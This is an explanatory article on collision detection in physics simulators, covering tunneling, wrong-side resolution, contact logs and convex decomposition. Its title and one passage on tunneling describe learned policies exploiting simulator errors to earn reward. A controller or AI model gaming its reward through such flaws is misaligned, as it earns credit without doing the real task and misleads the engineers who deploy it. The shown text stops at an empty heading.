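# Collision detection failures and tunneling in physics simulators, and how learned agents exploit them

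## How a physics simulator decides that two bodies touch

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how bodies move under gravity, motors and contact with one another. Game studios use them to make crates fall and cars crash, and roboticists use them to train and test controllers before running them on real machines. Simulated bodies stay apart only because one routine, collision detection, detects that they touch and another computes a force that pushes them apart. When collision detection misses a contact or gets it wrong, a robot's hand can sink into a table, or a ball can pass through a wall without slowing down, which engineers call tunneling. A controller trained by trial and error in the simulator keeps whatever behavior scores well, which can include behavior that works only because of such an error.

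### One time step

Most robotics simulators advance in fixed time steps rather than stopping at the exact moment of each impact, because predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides each time step into three routines: computing the motion of bodies without contact, detecting collisions, and computing contact forces. The description below follows the order in the *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a simulator popular among people who train robot controllers.

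1. The simulator places every body at the position that the previous step produced.
2. In the broad phase, it discards the pairs of bodies that are too far apart to touch.
3. In the narrow phase, it examines the surviving pairs closely and writes a list of contacts.
4. It adds up the forces that do not come from contact, such as gravity, motors, springs and drag.
5. It solves for the contact forces.
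6. It updates the velocities and then the positions.

Many descriptions put the ordinary forces first. The difference is harmless, since the contact list normally depends on positions alone.

For the last stage the standard recipe is semi-implicit Euler integration. With a time step $h$, acceleration $a$, velocity $v$ and position $q$, it reads

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}.$$

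The new velocity carries the body in a straight jump to its new position, and the simulator computes nothing about the places in between.

The starter example in *Collisions*, a chapter from the manual of Newton, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, drops a ball of radius 0.5 m whose center starts 2 m above the floor. It takes 600 time steps per simulated second. Under ordinary gravity and the recipe above, the ball is 2.7 mm above the floor after step 331. By then it moves at about 5.4 m/s, or 9 mm per step, so after step 332 it is 6.3 mm inside the floor, and it is never exactly touching the floor at the end of a step. Discrete collision detection tests for overlap only at these end-of-step positions, so it can miss a collision if a fast body is in front of a thin wall at one check and behind it at the next.

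### From all pairs to a list of contacts

A scene with $n$ shapes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 shapes make 4,950. The broad phase avoids examining most of them. The simulator wraps each shape in a box whose sides run parallel to the coordinate axes, because testing two such boxes for overlap takes only a few comparisons. A common method, sweep-and-prune, projects the boxes onto a line as intervals, sorts the interval endpoints, and keeps only the pairs whose intervals overlap. MuJoCo uses the line along which the shapes are most spread out, then searches a tree of smaller boxes within each remaining pair. Newton also offers a plain test of all pairs, which its developers recommend for scenes with fewer than 100 shapes.

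A box is always at least as large as the shape inside it, so a sound broad phase may waste some work by keeping a pair that turns out not to touch, but it does not drop a pair that overlaps at that instant. A collision filter, which is a rule in the model, can still exclude an overlapping pair from testing.

The narrow phase works on collision shapes, the simplified geometry that stands in for the detailed visual mesh. For simple shapes, it can use a formula. The distance between two balls, for instance, is the distance between their centers minus the two radii, and a negative result means overlap. For each touching or nearly touching pair, the narrow phase returns one or more contacts. Each contact holds a point (or a pair of points, one on each surface), a signed distance, and a normal, which is the direction in which the surfaces should push apart. When the signed distance is negative,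 its size is the penetration depth, the shortest distance one body must move to stop overlapping the other. A flat face needs several contacts to rest steadily. For example, MuJoCo returns up to four for a box on a plane.

The force computation receives only this list. Newton's developers note that their solver never uses the triangles of a mesh. This saves a great deal of time, but no later stage can correct a bad entry or add a missing one. Bad entries are not rare. Beker and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kenny Erleben in which none of eight methods for generating contact points gave correct results in every test.

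### Convex shapes and the GJK algorithm

A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Balls, boxes and cylinders are convex, and a mug is not. For pairs of convex shapes without a ready formula, most engines use the GJK algorithm, which Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi introduced in *A Fast Procedure for Computing the Distance Between Complex Objects* (1988). They found that the amount of computation grew roughly in proportion to the total number of corners of the two shapes. *GJK++* (Montaut, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2023) still called it the most effective solution for two convex bodies in three dimensions.

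GJK needs only one operation from each shape, the support function, which returns the point of the shape that lies furthest in a given direction. It combines the two shapes through their Minkowski difference, the set of all points $a - b$ with $a$ in shape $A$ and $b$ in shape $B$. If the shapes share a point, then $a = b$ for that point and the difference contains the origin; if they share none, it does not. A question about two shapes becomes a question about one shape and one point. The difference itself would be expensive to build, but its support function comes almost free, as *A Geometric Interpretation of the Boolean Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi Algorithm* (2015) sets out:

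$$S_{A-B}(v) = S_A(v) - S_B(-v).$$

For example, triangle $A$ has corners (0,0), (3,1) and (1,3), and triangle $B$ has corners (2,1), (5,3) and (4,4). GJK first searches in an arbitrary direction, here to the right, and then always toward the origin.

| Search direction | Furthest corner of A | Furthest corner of B the opposite way | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
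| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 3) | (−5, −3) |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The first difference lies to the right of the origin, so the next search goes left. The first two differences form a line segment that passes just below the origin, so the third search goes up, at right angles to the segment. The three differences form a triangle around the origin, which means the shapes overlap. GJK stops there, having computed three of the nine possible corner differences.

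If $B$ slides three units to the right, the first search gives (3,1) − (5,1) = (−2,0). A search from there toward the origin returns the same point, so no point of the difference is closer to the origin, and the shapes are 2 units apart. The corners (3,1) and (5,1) are the closest points of the two triangles, which Beker and colleagues call the witness points.

For shapes that overlap, the Expanding Polytope Algorithm (EPA) finds the penetration depth. It starts from the triangle that GJK ended with and looks for the edge nearest the origin, which here runs from (1,0) to (−5,−3) at a distance of 0.45. A support search outward across that edge finds a further point, (−1,−3), so EPA replaces the edge with two edges through the new point. The nearest edge is now the one from (1,0) to (−1,2), at a distance of 0.71, and nothing lies beyond it. The penetration depth is therefore 0.71, and moving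 $B$ by (0.5, 0.5) leaves the triangles just touching. EPA uses only current positions, so it does not take into account which side $B$ came from.

MuJoCo now uses its own versions of GJK and EPA by default. An older alternative, Minkowski Portal Refinement (MPR), also searches the Minkowski difference, and Newton uses MPR to compute penetration depth.

### Two meanings of "CCD"

The abbreviation CCD has two unrelated meanings in simulator manuals. In MuJoCo it stands for *convex* collision detection, the GJK-type routines just described. The settings `nativeccd`, `multiccd`, `ccd_tolerance` and `ccd_iterations` all concern the test of two convex shapes at a single instant. None of them prevents tunneling by itself, so a fast body can still pass through another when `nativeccd` is on. In *Advanced Collision Detection*, a chapter of NVIDIA's PhysX manual, CCD stands for *continuous* collision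 detection, which tests for contact along the motion between two time steps and is meant to prevent tunneling. MuJoCo's own feature against tunneling is called speculative contacts, and the user must switch it on separately. Below, "continuous collision detection" is always written in full.

### Signed distance fields

GJK fails on a mug because the handle and the hollow make the shape non-convex. One remedy is to approximate the mug by several convex pieces. Another is a signed distance field (SDF), a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface, with a minus sign for points inside the body. For a ball with center $c$ and radius $r$, the SDF at a point $x$ is $|x - c| - r$. The direction in which the value rises fastest is the surface normal, so one query gives both the penetration depth and the direction out of the body. The normal is not unique where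 the field has a crease, such as at points equally far from two faces.

For an arbitrary mesh, the simulator computes the signed distance field in advance, stores it on a grid, and then looks up values from the grid. In Newton, the time per lookup does not depend on the number of triangles in the mesh. Its developers recommend a grid for every mesh that can collide, even a coarse one with 64 cells along the longest side. On an object 32 cm long, those cells are about half a centimeter wide. MuJoCo supports signed distance fields through plugins. Otherwise, it uses the mesh's convex hull for collisions, which fills in any hollow.

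### Contact offset and rest offset

A simulator can list a contact before two shapes overlap. In PhysX each shape has a contact offset, and the engine generates contacts when two shapes are closer than the sum of their offsets. NVIDIA gives a default offset of 0.02 m, so contacts begin when the shapes are less than 4 cm apart. With that setting, the falling ball would have a contact with the floor from step 327 onward, five checks before the first overlap.

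Once a contact is listed, the force between the shapes rises smoothly as they approach. It reaches the strength needed to hold them at a spacing set by a separate parameter, the rest offset. Two stacked bodies settle with their collision shapes separated by the sum of their rest offsets. A positive sum leaves a visible air gap, while a negative sum makes the shapes overlap slightly, which developers may want when the collision shape is slightly larger than the drawn one. Larger time steps need a larger difference between the rest offset and the contact offset to avoid jitter, but NVIDIA advises keeping that difference small because every early contact adds work for the solver.

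MuJoCo's nearest equivalent is the margin. Forces start when the distance between two surfaces falls below the sum of their margins. Another parameter, the gap, makes MuJoCo list contacts before that point, without applying any force.

### Hard and soft contact

Simulators differ in how they handle an overlap. Hard contact treats bodies as perfectly rigid. Under the Signorini condition, which Le Lidec and colleagues take as the physical ideal, a contact may push but never pull, and it pushes only while the surfaces are not separating. The force is just large enough to stop the approach, regardless of the depth of the overlap. Rigid bodies should never overlap, but fixed time steps make some overlap unavoidable, as the ball showed. Engines therefore add a correction, often the Baumgarte method, which sets a target separating velocity proportional to the depth. If the correction removes a fifth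 of the overlap per step, the ball's 6.3 mm shrinks to 0.7 mm in ten steps. Soft contact instead lets bodies remain overlapped while the contact force acts, as when an object presses into a stiff cushion. At rest, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the remaining overlap equals the load times the compliance (the softness of the contact). With a compliance of 0.01 mm per newton, a 50-newton load leaves an overlap of 0.5 mm for as long as it is applied. A small overlap in a soft simulator is therefore not a sign of failure.

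MuJoCo and Drake, a robotics simulator, use a formulation that cannot represent perfectly hard contact, while solvers of the kind that Bullet and PhysX use can. MuJoCo's developers argue that all real materials deform, so softness adds realism. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets the amount of softness for numerical convenience, without physical justification. Even Bullet may not produce perfectly hard contact, because its solver may stop at a fixed number of iterations before finishing the computation, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes.

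### Policy, reward and episode

Most of the learned controllers in later sections come from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes, such as joint angles and the position of an object, to what it does, such as the torque of each motor. After each action, the training program computes a reward using a formula the designer chose, such as the distance walked forward minus the energy spent. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until the robot falls, succeeds or runs out of time. Training changes the policy so that the total reward per episode rises on average. This takes an enormous number of attempts. Le Lidec and colleagues describe days or years of simulated time and billions of calls to the simulator, and one command in Newton can set up 1,024 copies of a scene to run in parallel. The reward depends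 on the positions, speeds and forces that the simulator computes, whether or not a real body could have produced them.

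## Tunneling: fast bodies, thin walls and fixed time steps

Bak and Hobbs (2019), in *Efficient n-to-n Collision Detection for Space Debris using 4D AABB Trees*, define two versions of the collision problem. The continuous version is to determine whether two objects overlap at any time up to some limit, while the discrete version considers only whole multiples of the time step. Tunneling occurs when the objects overlap within that limit, but only between time steps.

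Many programmers use "tunneling" more loosely. For example, ianqvist's *Tunneling explained* also counts shapes that get stuck in each other. The narrow sense is more useful for diagnosis, because an overlap that the simulator detects but corrects badly has a different cause and leaves different evidence.

### The tunneling condition

A ball of radius $r$ flying head-on at a flat wall of thickness $w$ overlaps the wall while its center is between a distance $r$ in front of the near face and $r$ behind the far face. Discrete collision detection registers the crossing only if at least one check finds the center in this zone, which has length $w + 2r$.

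At speed $v$ and time step $h$, the center moves $vh$ between checks. A stride no longer than the zone cannot step over it, so detection is certain when

$$v h \le w + 2r.$$

A longer stride may clear the zone. Suppose the ball starts at a random distance from the wall, so that the first check after its center enters the zone is equally likely to fall anywhere within one stride. The chance that the center is still in the zone is then $(w+2r)/(vh)$, and the simulator misses the remaining share of crossings:

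$$P_{\text{miss}} = 1 - \frac{w + 2r}{v h}.$$

A ball of radius 2 cm overlaps a wall 1 cm thick along 5 cm of its path. At 60 steps a second, the simulator always detects the collision at speeds up to 3 m/s, which the ball reaches after falling 46 cm. At 6 m/s the ball moves 10 cm per step and the simulator misses half of the crossings, rising to three quarters at 12 m/s. A time step of 2 ms raises the limit to 25 m/s, which the ball would reach after falling about 32 m.

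A single trial provides little information about the limit. In ianqvist's illustration, which runs at one update per second, a bullet at 34 pixels per second hits a wall and one at 89 pixels per second passes through it. The miss proves that the zone is shorter than 89 pixels, but a bullet at 34 pixels per second might also have missed from a slightly different starting point.

The zone in which the simulator can detect a collision grows with the thickness of the wall, so designers often make walls and floors thicker than they look. In *Continuous Collision*, a talk for game programmers, Catto (2013) points out that a fast enough ball still gets through a thicker floor unless the game also limits speed. Only a floor that is solid all the way down prevents tunneling at every speed, because it has no far side.

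At the other extreme, objects in low Earth orbit travel at 7,800 m/s. If two fragments, each a box 10 cm wide, meet head-on, they close at 15,600 m/s and overlap for only 20 cm of relative travel. The time step would have to be shorter than about 13 microseconds to guarantee that the simulator detects the overlap. Bak and Hobbs advise a step small enough to limit tunneling, but halving the step doubles the work of checking every object at every step.

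If both bodies move, $v$ in the formula is their relative speed. If the ball meets a large wall at a slant, only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the wall matters, so 6 m/s at 60 degrees from head-on counts as 3 m/s. Small obstacles are harder to handle because a body can hit them off-center. Two balls of radius 2 cm that meet head-on overlap over 8 cm of relative travel, but if their centers would pass 3 cm apart, they overlap over only 5.3 cm. This distance approaches zero as the contact becomes a graze, so no speed is low enough to guarantee that every graze is detected.

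An engine can rarely determine in advance how thick the next obstacle will be, so Unity, a game engine, offers a setting that doesn't depend on the obstacle's thickness. According to Unity's *PhysicsBody.collisionThreshold*, the engine switches to continuous collision detection when a body's movement exceeds the size of its shapes multiplied by an adjustable factor.

$P_{\text{miss}}$ applies to crossings with a random starting point. A learned policy that controls its own speed and starting position can repeat the crossings that go undetected, so even a small $P_{\text{miss}}$ may be enough for it to exploit.

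### Wrong-side resolution

Even when the simulator detects that the ball overlaps the wall, it can push the ball out through the far face. This is called wrong-side resolution, and it happens because penetration depth is defined as the shortest way out.

Let $x$ be the distance of the ball's center behind the near face, negative while the center is still in front. To leave through the near face the ball must move back by $x + r$. To leave through the far face it must move on by $w + r - x$. The forward exit becomes the shorter one as soon as $x > w/2$, that is, once the center has passed the middle of the wall. The push points the right way only in the near half of the zone, so a check is certain to find the ball in time only when

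$$v h \le r + \frac{w}{2}.$$

This speed is exactly half the limit for tunneling. For the same ball and wall at 60 steps a second, it is 1.5 m/s, which the ball reaches after falling about 11 cm. The table shows the share of crossings with each outcome, for random starting points and a contact hard enough to stop the ball at the first correct push.

| Speed | Travel per step | Stopped on the near side | Detected, sent out the far side | Never detected |
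|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.5 cm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 m/s | 3.3 cm | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 m/s | 5 cm | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 m/s | 10 cm | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 m/s | 20 cm | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

At 3 m/s every crossing produces a contact, but half of the balls still end up behind the wall. The contact may not slow these balls, because a hard contact can only push, and the normal points in the direction they are already moving. If a ball is leaving faster than the overlap correction requires, the solver applies no force. Soft contact makes tunneling worse at lower speeds, because braking takes several steps and the ball can sink past the middle of the wall before it stops.

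The developers of the FlatRedBall game engine call its collision system "historyless" because it ignores where objects were before. In an example from FlatRedBall's *Thin Polygon Problem*, a fast ball has almost crossed a surface by the next frame, and the engine moves it out on the far side. The developers concede that a person who saw only that frame might choose the same exit. They say objects can pass through thin shapes, get stuck inside them, or move to an unexpected place on the surface.

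They also warn that an object moving at 60 units per second will almost certainly have trouble with a wall 1 unit thick. At 60 updates per second, however, that object moves 1 unit per update and cannot skip the wall, so any trouble at that frame rate must come from the correction.

### What a contact offset adds

A contact offset starts contacts early, which lengthens the detection zone on both sides of the wall. Only the extension in front helps prevent tunneling, because a ball first detected behind the far face gets a contact whose normal points away from the wall, the direction in which the ball is already moving.

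Let $c$ be the sum of the two shapes' offsets. A check finds the ball in time whenever

$$v h \le c + r + \frac{w}{2}.$$

With the PhysX default of $c$ = 4 cm, the right-hand side is 6.5 cm, and the limit at 60 steps a second rises from 1.5 to 3.9 m/s. At 6 m/s the simulator stops 65 percent of the balls instead of 25 percent.

These figures assume that the solver makes full use of the early contact. The ordinary contact rule forbids any approach along the normal, which would stop the ball in mid-air. Catto gives a version for a contact at distance $d$, which allows the ball to close the gap within one step but go no further:

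$$v_n \ge -\frac{d}{h},$$

where $v_n$ is the relative velocity along the normal, negative during approach. A ball 3 cm from the wall may then approach at no more than 1.8 m/s at 60 steps a second. If it arrives at 3.5 m/s, the solver slows it to 1.8 m/s and it reaches the surface at the next check. Speculative contacts apply the same rule to gaps that the engine chooses according to how fast the body moves.

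A contact offset that is small relative to the distance a body travels per step does almost nothing to prevent tunneling. In an example from *The Tunneling Issue*, in the online textbook phys-sim-book, a point particle moves at 1 m/s toward a small square obstacle centered 5 mm ahead. Contact forces act only within about 0.1 mm, so none acts at the starting position. One 0.01 s step carries the particle 1 cm, past the obstacle. The final position is wrong even though it has no overlap, so phys-sim-book calls a test of the final distance inadequate.

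NVIDIA warns that a very large offset can produce odd behavior because PhysX code often assumes that contact points lie close to the surface of a convex shape.

### Surfaces without thickness

A triangle has no thickness, so a surface made of triangles has $w = 0$. The ball of radius 2 cm then has a zone of 4 cm, and the limits at 60 steps a second fall to 2.4 m/s for detection and 1.2 m/s for a push in the right direction. A single point has no zone against a triangle, so discrete detection could catch it only if a check happened to find it exactly on the surface.

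Closing the surface does not help if the simulator tests only the triangles. Suppose a block is 30 cm thick and the ball arrives at 6 m/s, moving 10 cm per time step. If the block is a solid box, the ball overlaps it along 34 cm of its path, so a 10 cm step cannot skip it. If the block is a hollow shell of triangles, the ball overlaps the front face along only 4 cm of its path, and 60 percent of balls skip that zone. They land inside the block without touching any triangles, so the simulator does not push them out, and the shell may then keep them in.

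The direction of the push is also uncertain. A solid has an inside, so a simulator can determine which way is out, even if it picks the wrong face. A lone triangle gives only the direction from its nearest point to the ball's center, which reverses when the center crosses the triangle. A simulator can instead use the order of the triangle's corners to define a front, but then it may push a body to the front when it belongs behind.

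*Contact and Collision*, from the manual for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, describes a discrete mesh collision test and warns that fast or thin objects can pass completely through each other in one time step.

PhysX restricts triangle meshes more strictly. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision*, a body that moves under forces cannot use a triangle mesh for contact unless the mesh has a signed distance field, which PhysX supports only in its GPU collision detection. The field gives the mesh an inside, which restores its thickness. This works best if the mesh is watertight, because PhysX has to create a surface over any hole. If the field's grid is too coarse, it can miss very thin parts, and bodies then pass through them at any speed.

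Thin bodies can tunnel from a standstill. Under the integration recipe described earlier, a body released from rest at 60 steps a second moves 2.7 mm in its first step. A sheet of paper is about 0.1 mm thick, so if it starts just above a triangle, that step takes it through. NVIDIA advises against paper-thin bodies, even with continuous collision detection on, because they always count as fast and the extra processing can make the simulation stutter.

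### Tunneling by rotation

*Continuous Collision Detection*, in the manual for the Cocos game engine, divides the penetration that discrete motion causes into a part due to movement and a part due to rotation. Rotation is easy to overlook because a body can spin quickly while its center barely moves.

If a rod 0.5 m long turns about one end at 20 rad/s, its tip moves at 10 m/s, or 17 cm per step at 60 steps a second. If the rod is 2 cm thick and swings toward a peg 1 cm wide, the two overlap for 3 cm of the rod's travel. A point at distance $s$ from the pivot moves $s\omega h$ per step, where $\omega$ is the rate of rotation and $h$ is the time step, so the simulator is certain to detect the collision only if the peg is within 9 cm of the pivot. Near the tip, it misses about 82 percent of crossings. With a time step of 2 ms, the tip moves 2 cm per step and the simulator detects every crossing,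 but a peg more than about 37 cm from the pivot can still come out on the wrong side of the rod.

A corner can also swing into a surface and out again within one step. Suppose a square 10 cm on a side has its center 6 cm above a floor and turns 90 degrees per step. If a face points down at one check, a face points down at every check, and the simulator finds 1 cm of clearance each time. Between checks, a corner swings about 1 cm into the floor. Catto calls such missed contacts glancing collisions. Box2D, Catto's engine for two-dimensional games, limits rotation to 90 degrees per step, which still allows the motion in this example. Catto acknowledges that some rotational tunneling remains, but accepts it because the aim is to keep objects from falling out of the game world and players never notice the rest. A simulation of a robot arm swinging a tool near a workbench may need a stricter standard.

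### Overlap in benchmark scenes

Bodies can also sink into each other while moving slowly, which the tunneling condition does not explain. Ferguson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics*, tested four simulators: Bullet, MuJoCo, Chrono and the rigid body solver of Houdini, a graphics program. Bullet did well on simple tests but produced overlaps at a time step of 0.01 s. A step of 0.001 s worked for most scenes, but a stack of five cubes and a scene with spikes needed steps as short as 0.0001 s.

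In their net of interlinked chains, tunneling happened gradually. At large time steps in Bullet, the links overlapped and drifted out of place, and some eventually passed through one another. A time step of 0.001 s helped prevent the tunneling but left small overlaps.

Scene size also mattered. When Ferguson and colleagues shrank the net to a tenth of its size, Bullet produced severe overlap even with a time step of 0.0001 s. Tunneling alone does not explain this. Under gravity, speeds in a scene a tenth as large are about a third as high, so with a step a tenth as long, bodies move only about a third as far per step relative to their size. Ferguson and colleagues suspect Bullet's design, because its documentation says the developers tuned it for larger scenes. In Chrono, a bolt sank into its nut and stuck at every time step they tried, from 0.01 to 0.0001 s, until they enlarged the whole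 scene tenfold.

*Affine Body Dynamics* (2022) also reports overlaps in Bullet at small time steps, which became more severe as the number of bodies or the time step grew. Both papers are good evidence that overlap can build up without high speeds. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary robot scenes, because each compares Bullet with its own method on scenes that are hard for Bullet.

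### Telling the events apart in a contact log

On video, a hand that ends up behind a tabletop looks the same whether the simulator never reported a contact, pushed the hand in the wrong direction, or reported the contact correctly but applied too little force. These failures can usually be told apart with a contact log that records, for every step, the positions of both bodies and the distance, normal and force (or impulse, force multiplied by time) of each contact between them.

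The log has to be complete for this purpose. PhysX reports contacts only for pairs that the user asks about, and it can leave out contacts whose force is below a chosen threshold. By default it also leaves out contacts between a kinematic body, which follows a prescribed path regardless of the forces on it, and a fixed body or another kinematic one. A simple check is to move the hand slowly into the table first and confirm that an entry appears.

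The table shows a possible log for the ball of radius 2 cm and the wall 1 cm thick, without a contact offset. Positions are measured from the wall's near face to the ball's center.

| Event | Center at successive checks | Logged overlap | Direction of the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact never reported | −4 cm, +6 cm | none | none |
| Wrong-side resolution | −3 cm, +2 cm, +7 cm | 1 cm | onward, through the wall |
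| Contact too weak | −1.8 cm, −1.4 cm, −1.0 cm | 0.2 cm, 0.6 cm, 1.0 cm | back toward the start |

If the simulator never reported a contact, the distance the body moved in a single step can show whether it tunneled. The relevant step is one in which the body changes sides with no contact entry showing overlap before or after. If the distance exceeds $w + 2r$, or the matching length for other shapes, the body tunneled, and a rerun with a much shorter time step should produce the missing entry. If the body crossed slowly and there is still no entry, speed is not the cause, and a collision filter may exclude the pair or the collision shape may have a gap that the drawn object doesn't have.

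Wrong-side resolution does leave an entry. It can be detected by comparing the contact normal at the first step with a negative distance to the side the body came from. If the normal points through the wall, the simulator resolved the contact toward the wrong side. The normal needs care in PhysX because its direction depends on the order of the two bodies in a pair, which is not fixed. The force is less reliable than the normal because it may be zero if the ball is already moving out fast enough. In soft contact, MuJoCo can also push two bodies apart while they are already separating, which is expected behavior.

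A contact that is too weak appears as a run of entries with the correct normal and a growing overlap, while the contact force stays below the force pushing the body in. With the compliance of 0.01 mm per newton used earlier, a motor would have to press a fingertip of the ball's size with 2,500 newtons to reach the middle of the wall, but at 1 mm per newton, 25 would be enough. PhysX also lets users limit the impulse of a contact, and NVIDIA warns that this can let bodies pass through each other. At 60 steps a second, a motor pressing with 50 newtons delivers 0.83 newton-seconds per step. A limit of 0.5 newton-seconds holds the contact force to 30 newtons, which leaves a net push of 20 newtons into the wall. Very unequal masses can have a similar effect because they make it harder for the solver to reach an accurate answer.

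A long push of this kind may end with a reversed contact normal, because the far face becomes the shorter way out once the body's center passes the middle of the wall. The log should start at the first overlap, since a log of only the last few steps would make a weak contact look like wrong-side resolution.

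## Collision shapes that differ from the object

A contact log records contacts with the collision shape, which usually differs from the visual mesh on the screen. Every entry can therefore be correct for the collision shape and still be wrong for the visible object. Engineers accept the difference because a detailed mesh is slow to test. *I2CD* (2026), which proposes predicting collision shapes directly from an image, reports that meshes from current generative tools have around a million triangles and that nearly all contain small defects. GJK also requires convex shapes, and few household objects are convex.

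### Four replacements for a visual mesh

The simplest replacement for an object's mesh is a set of primitives, such as boxes, spheres or capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), fitted by hand. *VisACD* (2026) describes this as normal practice for games and physics engines. Contact tests between primitives are fast, but the fit is often loose. A box around a round mug of radius 4 cm has corners 5.7 cm from the axis, so a finger can hit a corner 1.7 cm before it would reach the mug.

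A convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the mesh. It fills every hollow, including the inside of a mug, the opening of its handle, and a hole in a plate. Newton's function for simplifying meshes uses a hull by default. It also replaces the displayed mesh, so the error is visible on screen unless the user asks to keep the original mesh for display. According to *I2CD*, physics engines also accept a raw mesh and substitute a single hull without warning, so the scene looks plausible but has the wrong collision shape.

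A convex decomposition represents an object with several hulls, which can leave a handle open. Each hull still fills the hollows of its own piece, so curved walls become flat facets with steps between them. Most robotics simulators compute forces at separate contact points, and overlapping pieces can create such points inside the body, as *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) notes. In Drake's hydroelastic contact model, which spreads the force over an area, gaps between pieces can distort the pressure.

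A distance grid can represent hollows, but it can lose thin walls. Suppose the cells are 5 mm wide and a wall 2 mm thick runs midway between two layers of grid points. Both layers store a distance of +1.5 mm, and linear interpolation between them gives the same value. The distance is never negative, so the simulator never registers an overlap. If the wall's position relative to the grid is random, the simulator misses it in 60 percent of cases. Cells 1 mm wide would always put a layer of points inside the wall, but a full grid would then need 125 times as many cells. Newton can limit the computation to a thin band around the surface, which saves much of the memory a full grid would use.

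A simulator can also miss contacts because of how it reads the grid. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Detection* describes a test for non-convex bodies that looks up the distance at mesh vertices and then along edges. To save time, Genesis skips the edges if it finds a vertex contact. If two bodies touch at a vertex in one place and cross edges in another, Genesis therefore detects only the vertex contact.

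### A hole made of four boxes

Suppose a robot must insert a square peg 15 mm wide into a square hole 16 mm wide in a plate, with 0.5 mm of clearance on each side. The convex hull of the plate has no hole, so the peg stops on the surface. Four boxes reproduce the hole exactly if two of them run the full width of the plate and the other two fit between them.

Any error in the boxes has to be much smaller than the clearance. If each box intrudes 0.2 mm into the hole, the clearance falls to 0.3 mm, and if each intrudes 0.5 mm, the peg jams. A margin also reduces the clearance. In Newton, surfaces at rest stay apart by the sum of their margins, and one example in the manual sets a margin of 1 mm. If the peg and the boxes both had that margin, their surfaces would stay 2 mm apart, and the peg could not enter.

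With a round hole, four boxes are no longer exact. If a round peg 15 mm in diameter sits in a round hole 16 mm in diameter, its center can move 0.5 mm off the axis in any direction. If four boxes form a square that just encloses the hole, the center can still move 0.5 mm sideways, but it can move 0.71 mm toward a corner. Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Precise Assembly*, give the extra play for a polygon of $n$ sides drawn around the circle, with clearance $c$:

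$$c\left(\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)} - 1\right).$$

If the polygon lies inside the circle instead, with its corners on the rim, the middle of each side extends into the hole by $r(1 - \cos(\pi/n))$, where $r$ is its radius. Bronars and colleagues point out that rings of boxes in earlier benchmarks have this error. The table compares the two constructions for the 16 mm hole.

| Sides | Polygon around the circle: furthest the peg can move off center | Polygon inside the circle: clearance left |
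|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 mm | none, peg blocked |
| 8 | 0.54 mm | none, peg blocked |
| 16 | 0.51 mm | 0.35 mm |
| 32 | 0.50 mm | 0.46 mm |

When a polygon approximates a round hole, one drawn around the circle removes a little wall and makes insertion slightly too easy, while one drawn inside the circle adds wall and can make insertion impossible. Automatic decomposition tends to add wall, because the convex hull of each piece spans its part of the curved wall with a flat facet inside the hole.

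### How CoACD divides a shape

It is possible to divide any mesh exactly into convex pieces, but practical methods produce a great many small ones. CoACD, which Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search*, introduced, accepts pieces that are only nearly convex. It works as follows:

1. It measures the concavity of the shape, which is how far the shape differs from its convex hull.
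2. If the concavity is below a threshold, it outputs the hull.
3. Otherwise, it searches for a good cutting plane.
4. It cuts the mesh along that plane and closes the cut surfaces, so that both parts are solid again.
5. It repeats the process on each part.
6. At the end, it merges neighboring pieces if their combined concavity stays below the threshold.

Because a plane separates the two parts after each cut, their hulls cannot overlap.

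The concavity measure uses the Hausdorff distance between two sets of points. For every point in one set, this takes the distance to the nearest point in the other, in both directions, and keeps the largest value. CoACD applies it twice:

$$\text{Concavity}(S) = \max\big(H_b(S),\, H_i(S)\big).$$

$H_b$ compares the surface of the shape with the surface of its hull, and $H_i$ compares their interiors. A poor fit can make one large while the other stays small. A hollow ball with a small opening has almost the same outer surface as its hull, so $H_b$ is only about the radius of the opening, while $H_i$ is about the inner radius of the ball. For a solid ball with a narrow, deep hole, $H_b$ is the depth of the hole, while $H_i$ is only its radius.

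If the plate from the last example is 10 mm thick, its concavity is 8 mm, because its hull covers the hole and the center of that cover is 8 mm from the nearest edge of the real plate.

Sampling the interior is slow, so in practice CoACD replaces $H_i$ with the radius of a ball that has the same volume as the extra material:

$$R_v(S) = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3\,(V_{\text{hull}} - V_S)}{4\pi}}.$$

Wei and colleagues found that $R_v$ often overestimates $H_i$, so they multiply $R_v$ by 0.3 by default. For the plate, this reduces $R_v$ from 8.5 mm to 2.5 mm. The concavity stays at 8 mm because $H_b$ is larger.

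CoACD chooses each cut from equally spaced planes parallel to the three coordinate planes. Judging one cut at a time does not work for the square hole, because any single plane leaves at least one piece with a concavity of 8 mm, so all first cuts look equally bad. A greedy method may then cut through the middle, which leads to six pieces before merging. The better sequence cuts along one edge of the hole, then along the opposite edge, and then between the two blocks that remain. These three cuts leave four convex pieces.

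CoACD finds such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of cuts and runs more trials on those that have scored well. The score is based on the concavity of the worst piece after each cut. CoACD then adjusts the position of the first cut in the best sequence, makes only that cut, and searches again. By default it looks three cuts ahead, just enough for the square hole. On 61 test shapes, Wei and colleagues got an average of 34.5 pieces with the search and 49.9 with a greedy version that used the same threshold.

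### What the threshold allows

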